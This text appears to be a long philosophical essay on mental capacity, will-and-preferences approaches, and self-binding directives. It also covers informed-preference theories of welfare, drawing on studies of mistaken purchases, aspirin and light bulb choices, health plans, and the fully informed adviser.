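If assessors could overrule anyone who seemed to be making a mistake, three-quarters of their findings about ordinary patients would be wrong. Letting them overrule only the second group solves most of this problem. But the last row shows what happens if assessors expect patients with a psychiatric diagnosis to choose badly, and so call half of those patients' sensible choices mistakes. Having several assessors would not help much if they all shared this prejudice.

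A claim that a condition makes mistakes common also needs evidence. Hawkins acknowledges that researchers can't simply count deaths, because choosing death is not always a mistake. She suggests following patients with anorexia for years and comparing the quality of life of those who recover and those who don't. Such a study would be useful, but it couldn't include the views of patients who died after refusing treatment.

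The present system isn't free of doctors' values either. Auckland (2024), in the *Introduction* to a book on mental disorder and decision-making, draws on court judgments and interviews with doctors in England and Wales. She argues that assessors already judge patients' values but have to disguise this. If they think a belief comes from an illness, they say that the patient can't "use or weigh" the information, when they actually object to how much weight the patient gives it. Auckland would prefer to add an explicit ground to the Mental Capacity Act for cases where a disorder has caused or altered the values behind a decision.

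Auckland would judge capacity by where a patient's values come from, and Hawkins by whether acting on them would harm the patient. The two proposals give different results for Mr B, whose religious beliefs came from hallucinations but meant a great deal to him. Under Auckland's, he would probably lack capacity, though the people deciding for him would have to take his faith seriously. Under Hawkins's, he could decide for himself unless his choice was clearly a serious mistake for someone with his beliefs. Hawkins's approach seems better suited to finding out what is good for him, because a belief that started in an illness can still become part of what makes a person's life worth living.

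### Best interests, or will and preferences

When someone in England or Wales lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act requires others to decide in her best interests. They must take her wishes and feelings into account but need not follow them. Auckland compares this to a cliff edge, because a patient who just passes the capacity test can make any choice, however harmful, while others decide for one who just fails. She finds that courts have given patients' wishes varying weight and that doctors and care workers still tend to be cautious and paternalistic. Auckland proposes that a person's wishes should determine what is in her best interests unless following them risks significant harm, and sometimes even when it does.

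England and Wales have a separate law for treating mental disorder, the Mental Health Act 1983. As Craigie described it in 2013, the Act let doctors treat a patient for a mental disorder against her will even if she had the capacity to refuse. The Mental Capacity Act gives doctors no such power over a competent patient who refuses treatment for a heart condition.

In guidance from 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities called on countries to stop removing people's right to decide because they fail a test of decision-making ability, and to abolish every system in which one person decides for another. Even in a crisis, countries should support people in making decisions and follow their "will and preferences" instead of their best interests. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* (Donnelly, 2016) examines this guidance, which isn't legally binding.

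| | Four abilities alone | With Hawkins's addition | UN committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who thinks his doctors are impostors | Others decide | Others decide | He decides |
| Terence | He decides | Others decide | He decides |
| Donna | She decides | Others decide, if her state counts as a condition | She decides |
| Patient with severe anorexia for many years, who passes the test | She decides | She probably decides | She decides |

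The committee's supporters can accept that Donna is wrong about what is good for her and still hold that nobody may overrule her. They could add that others have often been badly wrong about what is good for disabled people, and that an offer of help might have changed her mind, while force would only have frightened her.

Donnelly agrees with much of this. People who can't pass a capacity test may still have values and a sense of who they are, and these are still their own even if they need help to act on them. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska makes a similar point about some people with dementia, who can no longer follow the facts of a decision but still care about things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks others should help them pursue what they care about, within reason, even when it conflicts with an earlier written instruction.

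But Donnelly denies that following people's stated wishes always respects them. They may have poor support, there may be no time to build the trust that support needs, or a relative may have manipulated them. Her example is someone living in extreme self-neglect who refuses all help and all attempts to talk. Walking away might comply with that person's wishes, but it could also be a form of indifference. Donnelly would have the law give people's wishes more weight and more support, but still allow others to decide for them in a limited number of cases.

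When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee asks for the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. Donnelly thinks this can hide the fact that someone else is deciding. She quotes the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound impairments. When Sesha is ill, neither Kittay nor a devoted carer can tell what hurts, so if they choose a treatment, they are deciding for her. Donnelly thinks it is safer to admit this than to describe the decision as Sesha's own, especially since Sesha can't object.

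Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, wants to judge the process by which others come to understand a person, including whether it respects her rights. Skowron thinks it is a misreading to take "best interpretation" to mean the most accurate account of what somebody already wants, because asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. Someone who learns of a new option may come to want it, which is usually harmless, but someone whose carer undermines her confidence may stop asking for things. An accurate report of her wishes afterwards would not show whether the change was harmless.

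He also argues that everyone's words need interpreting. "Do whatever you like" can express a boss's trust, or a patient may say it to a nurse because she feels she has no choice. The committee's supporters could therefore respond to Donna without calling her incompetent, by asking whether "no more treatment" is a settled wish to die or a way of saying that she can't bear today. But if she clearly repeats her refusal after every offer of help, interpretation can't justify giving her the antibiotics.

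### Instructions for one's own next episode

Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania and depression, often with long periods of good health between them. Someone with the disorder may know from experience what she will want during an episode and how she will feel about it later. In a self-binding directive, she instructs her doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time, much as Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast even if he begged to be released. The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

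Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with the condition. Of these, 719, or 77%, thought it would be a good idea for people to be able to bind themselves in this way, while 90, or 10%, did not. The researchers then looked at the 565 people who had clearly explained their views:

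| | Number | Said illness distorts their thinking | Said their thinking when unwell is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 | 89% | 2% |
| Unsure | 37 | 22% | 14% |
| Against | 65 | 12% | 40% |

One supporter wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Opponents raised human rights concerns and practical problems, such as how to write a directive and when doctors should apply it. Even among the 193 people who said they had been detained under mental health law, 165 (85%) were in favour.

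The survey has serious limits. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. People who had broken off contact with mental health services in anger may have been less likely to take part. The question also began with the remark that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

Another difficulty is that most people presumably answered while they were well. It isn't surprising that they trusted their judgement then more than their judgement in an episode, and some might have answered differently during one. But they have been in both states, which gives them something like the experience that Mill required of a competent judge, and many mentioned their own experiences of mania, psychosis or suicidal feelings. Their preference for being treated is therefore better evidence of their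 interests than a refusal during an episode, though it isn't conclusive.

Gergel and colleagues think their survey results challenge the UN committee's view that involuntary treatment always violates human rights. A survey can't settle what rights people have, but this one does reveal a problem with the committee's principle that doctors should follow a patient's will and preferences. When a patient asks in March for treatment that she refuses in June, both the request and the refusal express her will, and the principle doesn't specify which one doctors should follow. If they always follow the refusal, she can never get the protection she asked for.

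Doctors also have to decide when a directive takes effect. People often want treatment to begin early, before an episode does much damage, but at that stage they may still pass a capacity test. If doctors wait until a woman clearly fails the test, she may already have spent her savings or left her job, but if they act at the first sign of trouble, they may override a competent woman who is in high spirits or has changed her mind. A patient can reduce this risk by describing her own warning signs in the directive, such as going three nights without sleep, so that her doctors don't have to rely on a general description of bipolar disorder.

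Directives of this kind depend on having been ill before. Terence, in his second bout of anorexia, might have written one while he was stable. Donna could have asked her doctors to keep treating her if she despaired again after an operation, since she had been through that once and recovered. But she had no reason to expect her husband would leave her while she was in hospital, and she went into the second operation feeling well.

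## Ill-informed preferences: mistaken purchases and what information corrects

The woman who bought the used car would have gone to another dealer if someone had told her the true mileage, whereas another fact would not have changed Donna's mind. Mistakes like the car buyer's are also easier to measure than most because they involve a price.

### A bad purchase and a missed one

A woman looks at a second-hand bicycle. The seller says it has never been in a crash, and she decides it is worth up to £300 to her. She pays £250. In fact, a car bent the frame last year and somebody straightened it. If the seller had told her this, she would have paid £180 at most.

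what she thinks she gains: 300 − 250 = £50

what she gains by her informed valuation: 180 − 250 = −£70

An economist who measures welfare by what people are willing to pay would record the sale as a £50 gain for the buyer. That figure is wrong by £120, the difference between her two valuations.

False beliefs also stop people from buying things that would suit them. Suppose another bicycle, a sound one, also costs £250. The woman has read, wrongly, that frames of this make tend to crack, so she values it at £200 and doesn't buy it. Had she known the truth, she would have valued it at £320. She has missed a gain of £70, though she thinks she has avoided a loss of £50. The missed gain is as large as the loss from buying the bent bicycle, but she is less likely to discover it, because a few weeks of riding may reveal a bad frame, while people seldom learn much about bicycles they didn't buy.

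| | Her valuation | Her valuation if she knew the truth | What she does at £250 | Result, compared with doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller hides a crash | £300 | £180 | Buys | −£70 |
| False rumour about the make | £200 | £320 | Walks away | −£70 |
| Seller exaggerates slightly | £300 | £260 | Buys | +£10 |

As the last row shows, a false belief does not always lead to a bad purchase. It does so only if the price falls between what the buyer thinks the bicycle is worth and what she would think it was worth if she knew the truth.

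### Whether the bicycle is a problem for the simplest theory

The woman presumably wants the bicycle to get to work and go riding on Sundays. Her wish to buy it is instrumental, like the wish for the used car, so the simplest theory counts only the rides, getting to work on time, and whatever else she could have done with £250. If the bicycle pulls to the left and is in a repair shop for half the winter, the theory implies that she should have kept her money. The theory can therefore accommodate the case, which is instead an objection to inferring people's welfare from what they buy.

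The actual-preference and informed-preference views differ on the £180 figure. On the informed-preference view, the purchase is bad for her because she would not have paid £250 if she had known more. On the actual-preference view, £180 is only her estimate of how well the bicycle will serve her, and it could be wrong, since the straightened frame might give her ten years of good riding. A defender of the informed-preference view can reply that she would have paid more if she had known that too.

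A lie can also concern something a buyer wants for its own sake. Suppose a collector wants to own the bicycle on which Eddy Merckx won the 1969 Tour de France, and a dealer sells him a copy as the original. He doesn't own Merckx's bicycle, so the simplest theory already implies that his desire is frustrated.

### The cherry pie

Heathwood's cherry pie example is harder to deal with, because the man wants the pie for its own sake and it really is cherry pie, but he doesn't know he is severely allergic to it. If he eats it, he will get exactly what he wanted and be worse off.

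The informed-preference view discounts his desire because he would probably lose it if he knew what the pie would do to him. Heathwood considers the pie, like the polluted river, good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because the reaction will frustrate other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike.

Heathwood thinks his solution has the advantage of not depending on a guess about what the man would want if he knew more. That guess is uncertain. Learning about the allergy would give the man a strong reason not to eat the pie, but the pie would smell just as good, so he might decide against eating it and still crave it. If the informed-preference view counts only final preferences, as the simplest theory does, then it matters whether the craving would go away.

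| | Actual-preference view | Informed-preference view |
|---|---|---|
| Severe allergy; the craving would go if he knew | Good in itself, bad overall | Not good for him even in itself |
| Severe allergy; the craving would remain | Good in itself, bad overall | Good in itself, bad overall |
| Mild itch; the craving would remain | Good in itself, good overall | Good in itself, good overall |

In the second row, both the informed-preference view and Heathwood's require adding up the consequences. They differ only in the first row, over whether the man misses anything if somebody takes the pie away before he can eat it. It seems that he does, because he sat down wanting something delicious and didn't get it, and a kind host would offer him another dessert to make up for it. Heathwood's view explains this more easily. The informed-preference view can explain the offer, since the man would enjoy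 the other dessert, but not why there was anything to make up for.

Both views imply that he shouldn't eat the pie if the allergy is severe. But to judge what people buy by their informed preferences, we need to know how far information changes what they want. Economists have studied this with ordinary goods.

### Aspirin

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin on its website for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose, directions and active ingredient, for $1.99. The people who paid more may have known something about Bayer, or they may have been making a mistake. To find out which, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, looked at what experts buy for themselves. They matched records of household purchases from 2004 to 2011 to a survey that asked shoppers to name the active ingredients in well-known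 headache remedies.

The average shopper got 59% of these questions right, compared with 85% for registered nurses and 89% for pharmacists. When buying headache remedies, the average household chose a national brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists did so 9% of the time.

Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than their knowledge of aspirin, so the researchers compared people who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. After these adjustments, a shopper who could name all the ingredients was 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than one who could name none. Employee discounts don't seem to explain the pattern, since it also appeared among people with health-care backgrounds who were not employed. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe, education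 and occupation made little difference.

Experts don't always buy the cheaper product. Chefs chose store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Chefs are still willing to pay extra for a national brand in most of these categories, which suggests that other shoppers aren't wrong to do so.

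Bronnenberg and colleagues use what pharmacists buy to infer what other shoppers would want if they were informed. To do this, they have to assume that Bayer is worth as much to an informed shopper as to an uninformed one. They point out that a placebo effect would make this assumption false. If Bayer relieves headaches better because people believe in it, telling them the truth could make them worse off.

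The placebo effect is also a problem for the simpler kind of informed-preference view. A shopper's informed self would choose the store brand, because once she knows that the tablets are equivalent, Bayer no longer works any better for her. In the ideal-adviser version, her informed self can instead consider what she would want for her uninformed self, who does get more relief from Bayer. Bayer costs $4.30 more for 100 tablets, or about four cents each, and an adviser might well think the extra relief is worth that. The false belief would then help her get what she wants, and the adviser might prefer that nobody corrected it.

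Without such an effect, the mistake is real but small for any one shopper. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone were as well informed as a pharmacist or physician, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain 4% of what they spend on headache remedies.

### Light bulbs

Researchers can inform some people at random and see what they buy, instead of comparing people who already know different things. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) did this with light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*. Compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent bulbs and lasted about eight times as long, but in 2010 Americans had them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them.

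The researchers ran one experiment online and another in shops. J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox* puts the number of participants at 2,620. Online, each participant received $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescent ones at fifteen different pairs of prices. Some then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, counting both bulbs and electricity, and had to work out the $40 difference in a short quiz. Others read about light-bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings, which gave them no reason to prefer either kind. Everyone then chose again. The researchers picked one of each person's thirty choices at random and carried it out, so any choice could cost real money.

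The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent pack, by $2.30 on average. When both packages cost the same, about 77% of informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb and the rest still chose incandescent bulbs. The share choosing fluorescent was 12 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

An increase of $2.30 is small beside a saving of $40. Some participants may already have known about the saving, and others may have disliked the light or cared little about money they would save over eight years. Some people received a version that also mentioned that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up, but the researchers couldn't detect any difference in its effect. The buyers who kept to incandescent bulbs probably weren't all confused, since even well-informed people don't always want the option that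 costs less.

This matters for policy because many countries had banned traditional incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that buyers overlooked the running costs. The online results suggest that, of every 100 shoppers facing equal prices, 65 would buy the fluorescent bulb anyway, 12 more would buy it if somebody explained the costs, and 23 would still prefer the incandescent. Suppose a ban is worth $2 to each of the 12 and costs each of the 23 $4 (the dollar amounts are invented):

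(12 × 2) − (23 × 4) = −$68

Allcott and Taubinsky use people's actual valuations and similarly find that ignorance and inattention about running costs don't by themselves justify a ban, though they could justify a subsidy of about $3 per bulb. Their calculations leave out pollution, which could justify stricter rules to protect other people.

They also assume that their lesson informed everybody who needed it and changed people's choices in no other way, which they call perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The screens may have persuaded some participants that they were supposed to buy the efficient bulb. Others may have typed in "$40" without taking in what it meant. In the shops, staff at a home-improvement chain gave the information to randomly chosen customers, but it had no clear effect on purchases. The researchers put the largest plausible effect at about 5 percentage points.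 Customers who didn't get the lesson could find other information in the shop, and the arithmetic was harder to learn in a busy aisle.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

A light bulb can be worth its running costs to someone who likes the light. Some American employers offer two health plans that differ mainly in what they cost. In one, the employee pays a higher premium but has a lower deductible, the amount she must pay towards her own treatment before the insurance starts paying. In this example, the insurance covers everything above the deductible:

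| Medical bills in the year | Low deductible: $2,500 premium, $500 deductible | High deductible: $1,000 premium, $1,500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 |

The low-deductible plan costs at least $500 more whether the employee is well or ill, so economists say that the high-deductible plan dominates it. These figures are invented, but Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates at roughly half of the firms they studied, across a wide range of medical needs. An employee who chose it could typically expect to save more than $500 a year.

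Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor reported in 2017 that most employees at one large American firm chose dominated plans. Such a choice is hard to defend as a matter of taste. Someone who hates risk should prefer the high-deductible plan in the table, since its worst year costs $2,500, compared with $3,000 for the other plan. An employee who would pay extra to avoid ever facing a large bill at the doctor's could get much the same comfort by choosing the high-deductible plan and putting the $1,500 she saves on premiums into a separate account.

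Her wish for the low-deductible plan is also instrumental. She wants treatment when she needs it and money for other things, and that is enough for both the actual-preference and informed-preference views to imply that she has chosen badly.

### Recovering an informed preference from choices

Few purchases are this clear. If an economist can't consult experts or inform buyers and ask again, she has to infer people's informed preferences from what they do.

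Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed starting with choices that don't depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of dishes on a counter. As Fumagalli explains their approach, one option is better for someone than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the approach doesn't determine which is better for her, unless the economist can set aside some of the choices as demonstrable mistakes. Bernheim later defined a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicted with the information available to her and she would have chosen differently without that error. Taken literally, this definition covers a buyer who misreads an honest advertisement but not the woman with the bent bicycle, because no information available to her contradicted the seller. To count her purchase as a mistake, an economist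 would have to use information she didn't have.

Another method is to model the mistake and then correct it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a version by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Suppose a man pays £60 for a ticket that could win £100. If he cares only about his average winnings, he must think his chance of winning is at least 60%. If the true chance is 30%, the ticket is worth £30 on average, and he would have refused it if he had known the odds. But if he enjoys gambling, he may have known the odds and thought the excitement worth at least £30, so his purchase alone doesn't show whether he made a mistake.

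Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, think economists have not taken this difficulty seriously enough. They describe a planner who can require everyone to take treatment A, require everyone to take treatment B, or let people choose. Suppose he knows that A would work for 60% of patients and B for 50%, but not how well patients choose. If they all choose as well as possible, the share of patients whose treatment works could be as high as 100%. If they all choose as badly as possible, it could be as low as:

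60% + 50% − 100% = 10%

Requiring A would help 60% of patients, so the planner can't tell whether letting people choose would be better or worse. To find out, he would have to know how often patients with different needs make mistakes, which their choices alone don't show. Manski and Sheshinski add that planners make mistakes too.

### Paying people to find out what they want

In these cases, somebody else tries to correct a person's preferences. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) instead studies whether people can be given a reason to inform themselves. For example, a company with a new product would like to know what it will be worth to customers once they are used to it, but customers haven't used it yet, and working out its value to them takes effort.

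The usual way to get an honest valuation is to ask someone for the most she would pay and then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her answer, she buys at that price, and otherwise she doesn't. She has no reason to misstate her valuation, because if she exaggerates she might have to pay more than she thinks the product is worth, and if she understates she might miss a bargain. But she can answer honestly while knowing almost nothing about the product.

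Camara and colleagues add a bet in which participants, before giving their own valuations, predict the average valuation that everyone will report. Those who predict well earn a large reward. Suppose a misleading advertisement makes everyone overvalue a new bicycle by £120. Asking more people won't help, because the average will also be £120 too high. But a participant who tests the bicycle learns what it is worth to her, which tells her something about how others who test it will answer. The bet therefore gives every participant a reason to investigate. The theory predicts that they will keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated. Some will then overvalue the bicycle and others will undervalue it, and in a large group these errors cancel out.

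Camara and colleagues prove that, with enough participants and large enough rewards, this method can produce the same estimate of the average valuation as if everyone had known their own valuation and reported it truthfully. Whether it does depends on how participants expect one another to behave. Even if they settle into an unhelpful pattern, the estimate is no worse than one based on the planner's initial beliefs, which the usual method without a bet can't guarantee.

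They also prove that no method can give this second guarantee for some other quantities that a company might want to know, such as how many people will buy at a given price or which price will bring in the most money. A small example shows why these are harder. Suppose ten people will eventually find that a new bicycle is worth £100 to five of them and £300 to the other five. At first they know only that it is worth £200 on average:

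| | Average valuation | Buyers at a price of £250 |
|---|---|---|
| If all ten report £200 | £200 | 0 |
| Once everyone has tried it | £200 | 5 |

Their reports give the right average but the wrong number of sales. The reports are also wrong about each of the ten people, so they are little help in judging what is good for a particular buyer.

The paper applies the same idea to a committee choosing between two policies for a whole population. In a simple case, members bet on the margin of the vote before voting, which gives them a reason to learn how each policy would affect them. In favourable conditions, the methods Camara and colleagues design lead to a choice that is close to the best available. These are mathematical results that assume the organiser can recruit and spend without limit, and that each person already has a valuation they can discover with some effort or expense.

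### Whether a rational person hides inside each buyer

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that such a valuation always exists, but in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* they accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several suppliers sell exactly the same energy at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needs to has made a mistake, because the cheapest option is best whatever her tastes. The dominated health plans look like another example.

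In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, and neither was missing any fact about mugs. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

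Economists who want to correct mistaken choices often ask what an ideally informed and rational person would choose. Infante and his co-authors imagine such a person, called SuperReasoner, who is otherwise just like an ordinary man named Joe. Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't tell from this how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If he can't settle this by reasoning either, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. He could make himself consistent by always choosing fruit, but he would have just invented that preference, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

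The objection to the informed-preference view is a dilemma. If informed preferences are attitudes people really have, each of us must contain a perfectly rational agent who holds them, and psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. If they are only attitudes people would have in other circumstances, it is unclear why they matter to the welfare of people as they are.

Fumagalli argues that the view doesn't require an inner agent, because its conditions apply to the preferences themselves and not to the mental process that produced them. We can ask whether a preference rests on accurate information and fits with the person's other preferences without assuming that an inner agent worked it out. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly separates whether someone reasons rationally from whether her attitudes fit together rationally, and argues that only the second is needed.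 As for hypothetical preferences, Fumagalli relies on his argument that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed and consistent ones.

He also thinks economists can often reconstruct such preferences from other evidence. They can ask factual questions to check that a buyer understands her options, as Allcott and Taubinsky did with their quiz, or track her eyes to see whether she looked at them all. If her choices still depend on how the options are presented, economists can set upper and lower limits on what an option is worth to her. Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Then buying it for $2 is good for her and buying it for $9 is bad, but her preferences don't determine whether buying it for $5 is good or bad.

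This is a good reply, but it implies that there is sometimes no answer. That seems right for the mug, since it is hard to believe that a student's welfare depends on whether she "really" values it at more than $5. It would be more troubling if a large decision, such as how much to save for old age, also had no answer. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond to a different critic, Hausman, and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

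The objection is a weak defence of the seller of the bent bicycle. Even if the buyer's informed valuation depended on how the seller described the crash, and fell anywhere between £160 and £200, she would still have lost between £50 and £90. False information can change a valuation much more than the choice between two honest descriptions does, and in such cases we can recognise a bad purchase without knowing exactly what an ideally rational buyer would have paid.

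### Whether people leave informed choices alone

If ignorance justifies correcting someone's choice, there should be less reason to interfere once that person is informed. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested whether people act on this principle. In his experiments, one participant faced a choice between a safe amount of money and a lottery. A second participant, who knew the lottery's odds and whose own payment didn't depend on the outcome, could let the first choose or impose one of the options. The first participant had to judge the odds from watching the lottery played, and Grossmann varied how much the participant could learn this way.

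When the chooser had full knowledge, the rate of intervention fell by more than 60%. Only a small minority intervened regardless of what the chooser knew, so most people seem to treat ignorance as a reason to intervene.

Those who stepped in didn't simply give the chooser what he would have wanted with full information. Grossmann models their decision with a weight, φ, that the intervener puts on her own preference. An option scores 1 for each of the two people who prefers it and 0 for each who doesn't:

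score = φ × (her preference) + (1 − φ) × (his preference)

If φ is 0, the intervener gives the chooser whatever he would choose if he were informed, which Grossmann takes to be Mill's position. In the second experiment, some interveners learned what the chooser preferred. This influenced what they imposed, but their own preferences seemed to matter about as much, which is consistent with a φ near one half.

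Interveners also favoured safety. When both people preferred the safe amount, the intervener imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, she imposed it in only 52.2%. So some interveners overruled a preference that they knew the chooser had and that they shared. Perhaps they expected the chooser to regret losing, or thought it wrong to gamble on someone else's behalf.

Telling the chooser the odds would often have made intervention unnecessary, and most participants who could send him information did. Those who didn't were more likely to intervene. They also tended to believe that his mistakes would lead him to the option they themselves preferred, so leaving him uninformed could get them that result. Grossmann estimates that about 3.3% of participants withheld information to give themselves a reason to overrule him.

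## Whether a fully informed self can be described, and why its wishes should count

Participants in Grossmann's experiments were fully informed once they knew the odds of one lottery. The ideal version of the informed-preference view defines a person's interests by what she would want for herself if she knew what every life open to her would be like. This is far more knowledge, and the view works only if she could have it and still be recognisably the same person.

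### Living every life

In 1994, Sobel argued that nobody could describe a fully informed self. A woman deciding whether to become a nun, a bond trader or the skipper of a fishing boat can read about all three lives, but she can't learn from reading what it is like to pray before dawn for forty years. So we might imagine that her informed self lives each life in turn.

A fully informed self who remembers the lives she has already led can't experience later ones as her ordinary self would. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Any of fifty kisses might have been a person's first, but once she has had one, none of the others can be. Similarly, someone who enters a convent after a career in bonds doesn't find out what it would have been like to enter at eighteen, knowing almost nothing of the world.

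Forgetting would solve this problem. The informed self could live one life, lose all memory of it and then live the next, rather as a taster rinses her mouth between wines. But she can't compare lives she has forgotten. If we ask for her opinion during each life instead, she may give three different answers:

| Asked while she is | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nun | Convent | Boat | Trading |
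| a skipper | Boat | Trading | Convent |
| a trader | Trading | Convent | Boat |

Taking a vote doesn't help, because the convent beats the boat, the boat beats trading, and trading beats the convent, each by two to one. The result is circular, like the preferences of the tenant who kept paying to change flats. We could give her back all her memories at the end and ask again, but then we would be consulting someone who remembers having had three careers, three sets of friends and three different opinions about God. It is hard to guess what she would want, or to see why her wishes should decide what is good for the woman we began with.

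This argument is strong against the claim that an adviser could rank every possible life, but weaker against a more modest claim. A defender could say that one life is better for the woman than another only when the nun, the skipper and the trader all agree that it is, and that otherwise neither is better. All three would presumably prefer their own life without ten years of toothache to the same life with it. The theory would then still apply to the car buyer, but it wouldn't settle the choice between the convent and the boat, which many people in the woman's position would also find hard.

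### A judge with no character of her own

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem about the adviser's personality. Norlin (1995), who reviewed it, illustrates the problem with two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream will have the same tastes whichever she eats, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of stubborn insensitivity is deciding which of her own sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to take on each character in turn, and would change so readily that she had no personality left with which to prefer one of them.

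Norlin doubts Rosati has shown that a fully informed adviser is impossible rather than very puzzling. A novelist can write convincingly about both kinds of person and still have a clear view about which she would rather be. But she imagines these lives from the standpoint of her own character, and it is unclear whether that amounts to full information.

Rosati also argues that people might have no reason to listen to the adviser even if she could exist. Consider a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know what this is like for them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them, and may then want her to be gentler. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may not care what this gentler version of herself wants. Norlin compares the woman to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order chocolate pie.

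According to Shemmer, Rosati is not sure how much this objection proves. She allows that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed view. But she worries that so much information might change someone's character for the worse.

Beaulieu (1997) answers another of Rosati's objections, that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. He would count her personal ideals among those motives. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason to listen to an adviser with more empathy. His answer doesn't help with a woman who is content to be blunt.

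Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about a person's options. If the adviser knew only what the person herself was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. The blunt woman's adviser would have only as much empathy as the woman herself could develop. This is close to the informed version of the view that Fumagalli defends, and it seems the best reply to Rosati for someone who wants to keep an adviser in the theory.

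### Choices that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman can't know beforehand what it will be like to love her child, and afterwards she will judge her life partly by that love. An adviser who has been through parenthood may have a mother's preferences, while one who hasn't lacks the information that matters most.

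In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer to be unmarried if she marries, and to be married if she does not. Her preferences therefore don't provide a stable standard for which is better for her. In one respect this problem is more troubling than the argument about living every life, because it arises with just two options.

The actual-preference view can sometimes break the tie by considering how much she would mind. Suppose that as a wife she would want to be single with a strength of 2, that as a single woman she would want to be married with a strength of 7, and that the two lives are otherwise equally satisfying:

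if she marries: −2

if she stays single: −7

On the simplest theory she should marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't. An adviser could make the same calculation, but the adviser would then be applying the actual-preference view, and the adviser's own preference about the marriage would contribute nothing.

### Advice a person could accept

Shemmer agrees that the argument about living every life defeats Railton's theory as philosophers usually state it. He then uses Williams's example of a man about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin to ask what the adviser could reasonably want for someone.

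The adviser wants the man to stop wanting the drink. But if his desire vanished for no reason he could understand, he would suffer a strange break in his mental life, which a sensible adviser would seldom want for him. If he first learned everything the adviser knows, he would become the adviser, and what suits the adviser may not suit him, as the caviar case showed. Shemmer therefore proposes that the adviser may want something for the man only if she could justify it to him, or to someone he has good reason to trust. The justification must rest on information that others can check and on aims that he already has or has good reason to adopt. The petrol case easily meets these conditions, because a laboratory can test the liquid and the man doesn't want to die.

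Shemmer says that this version escapes the objection about living every life, but gives no argument for this. He is probably right, because the adviser can no longer appeal to private experiences of other lives and so doesn't need to have had them.

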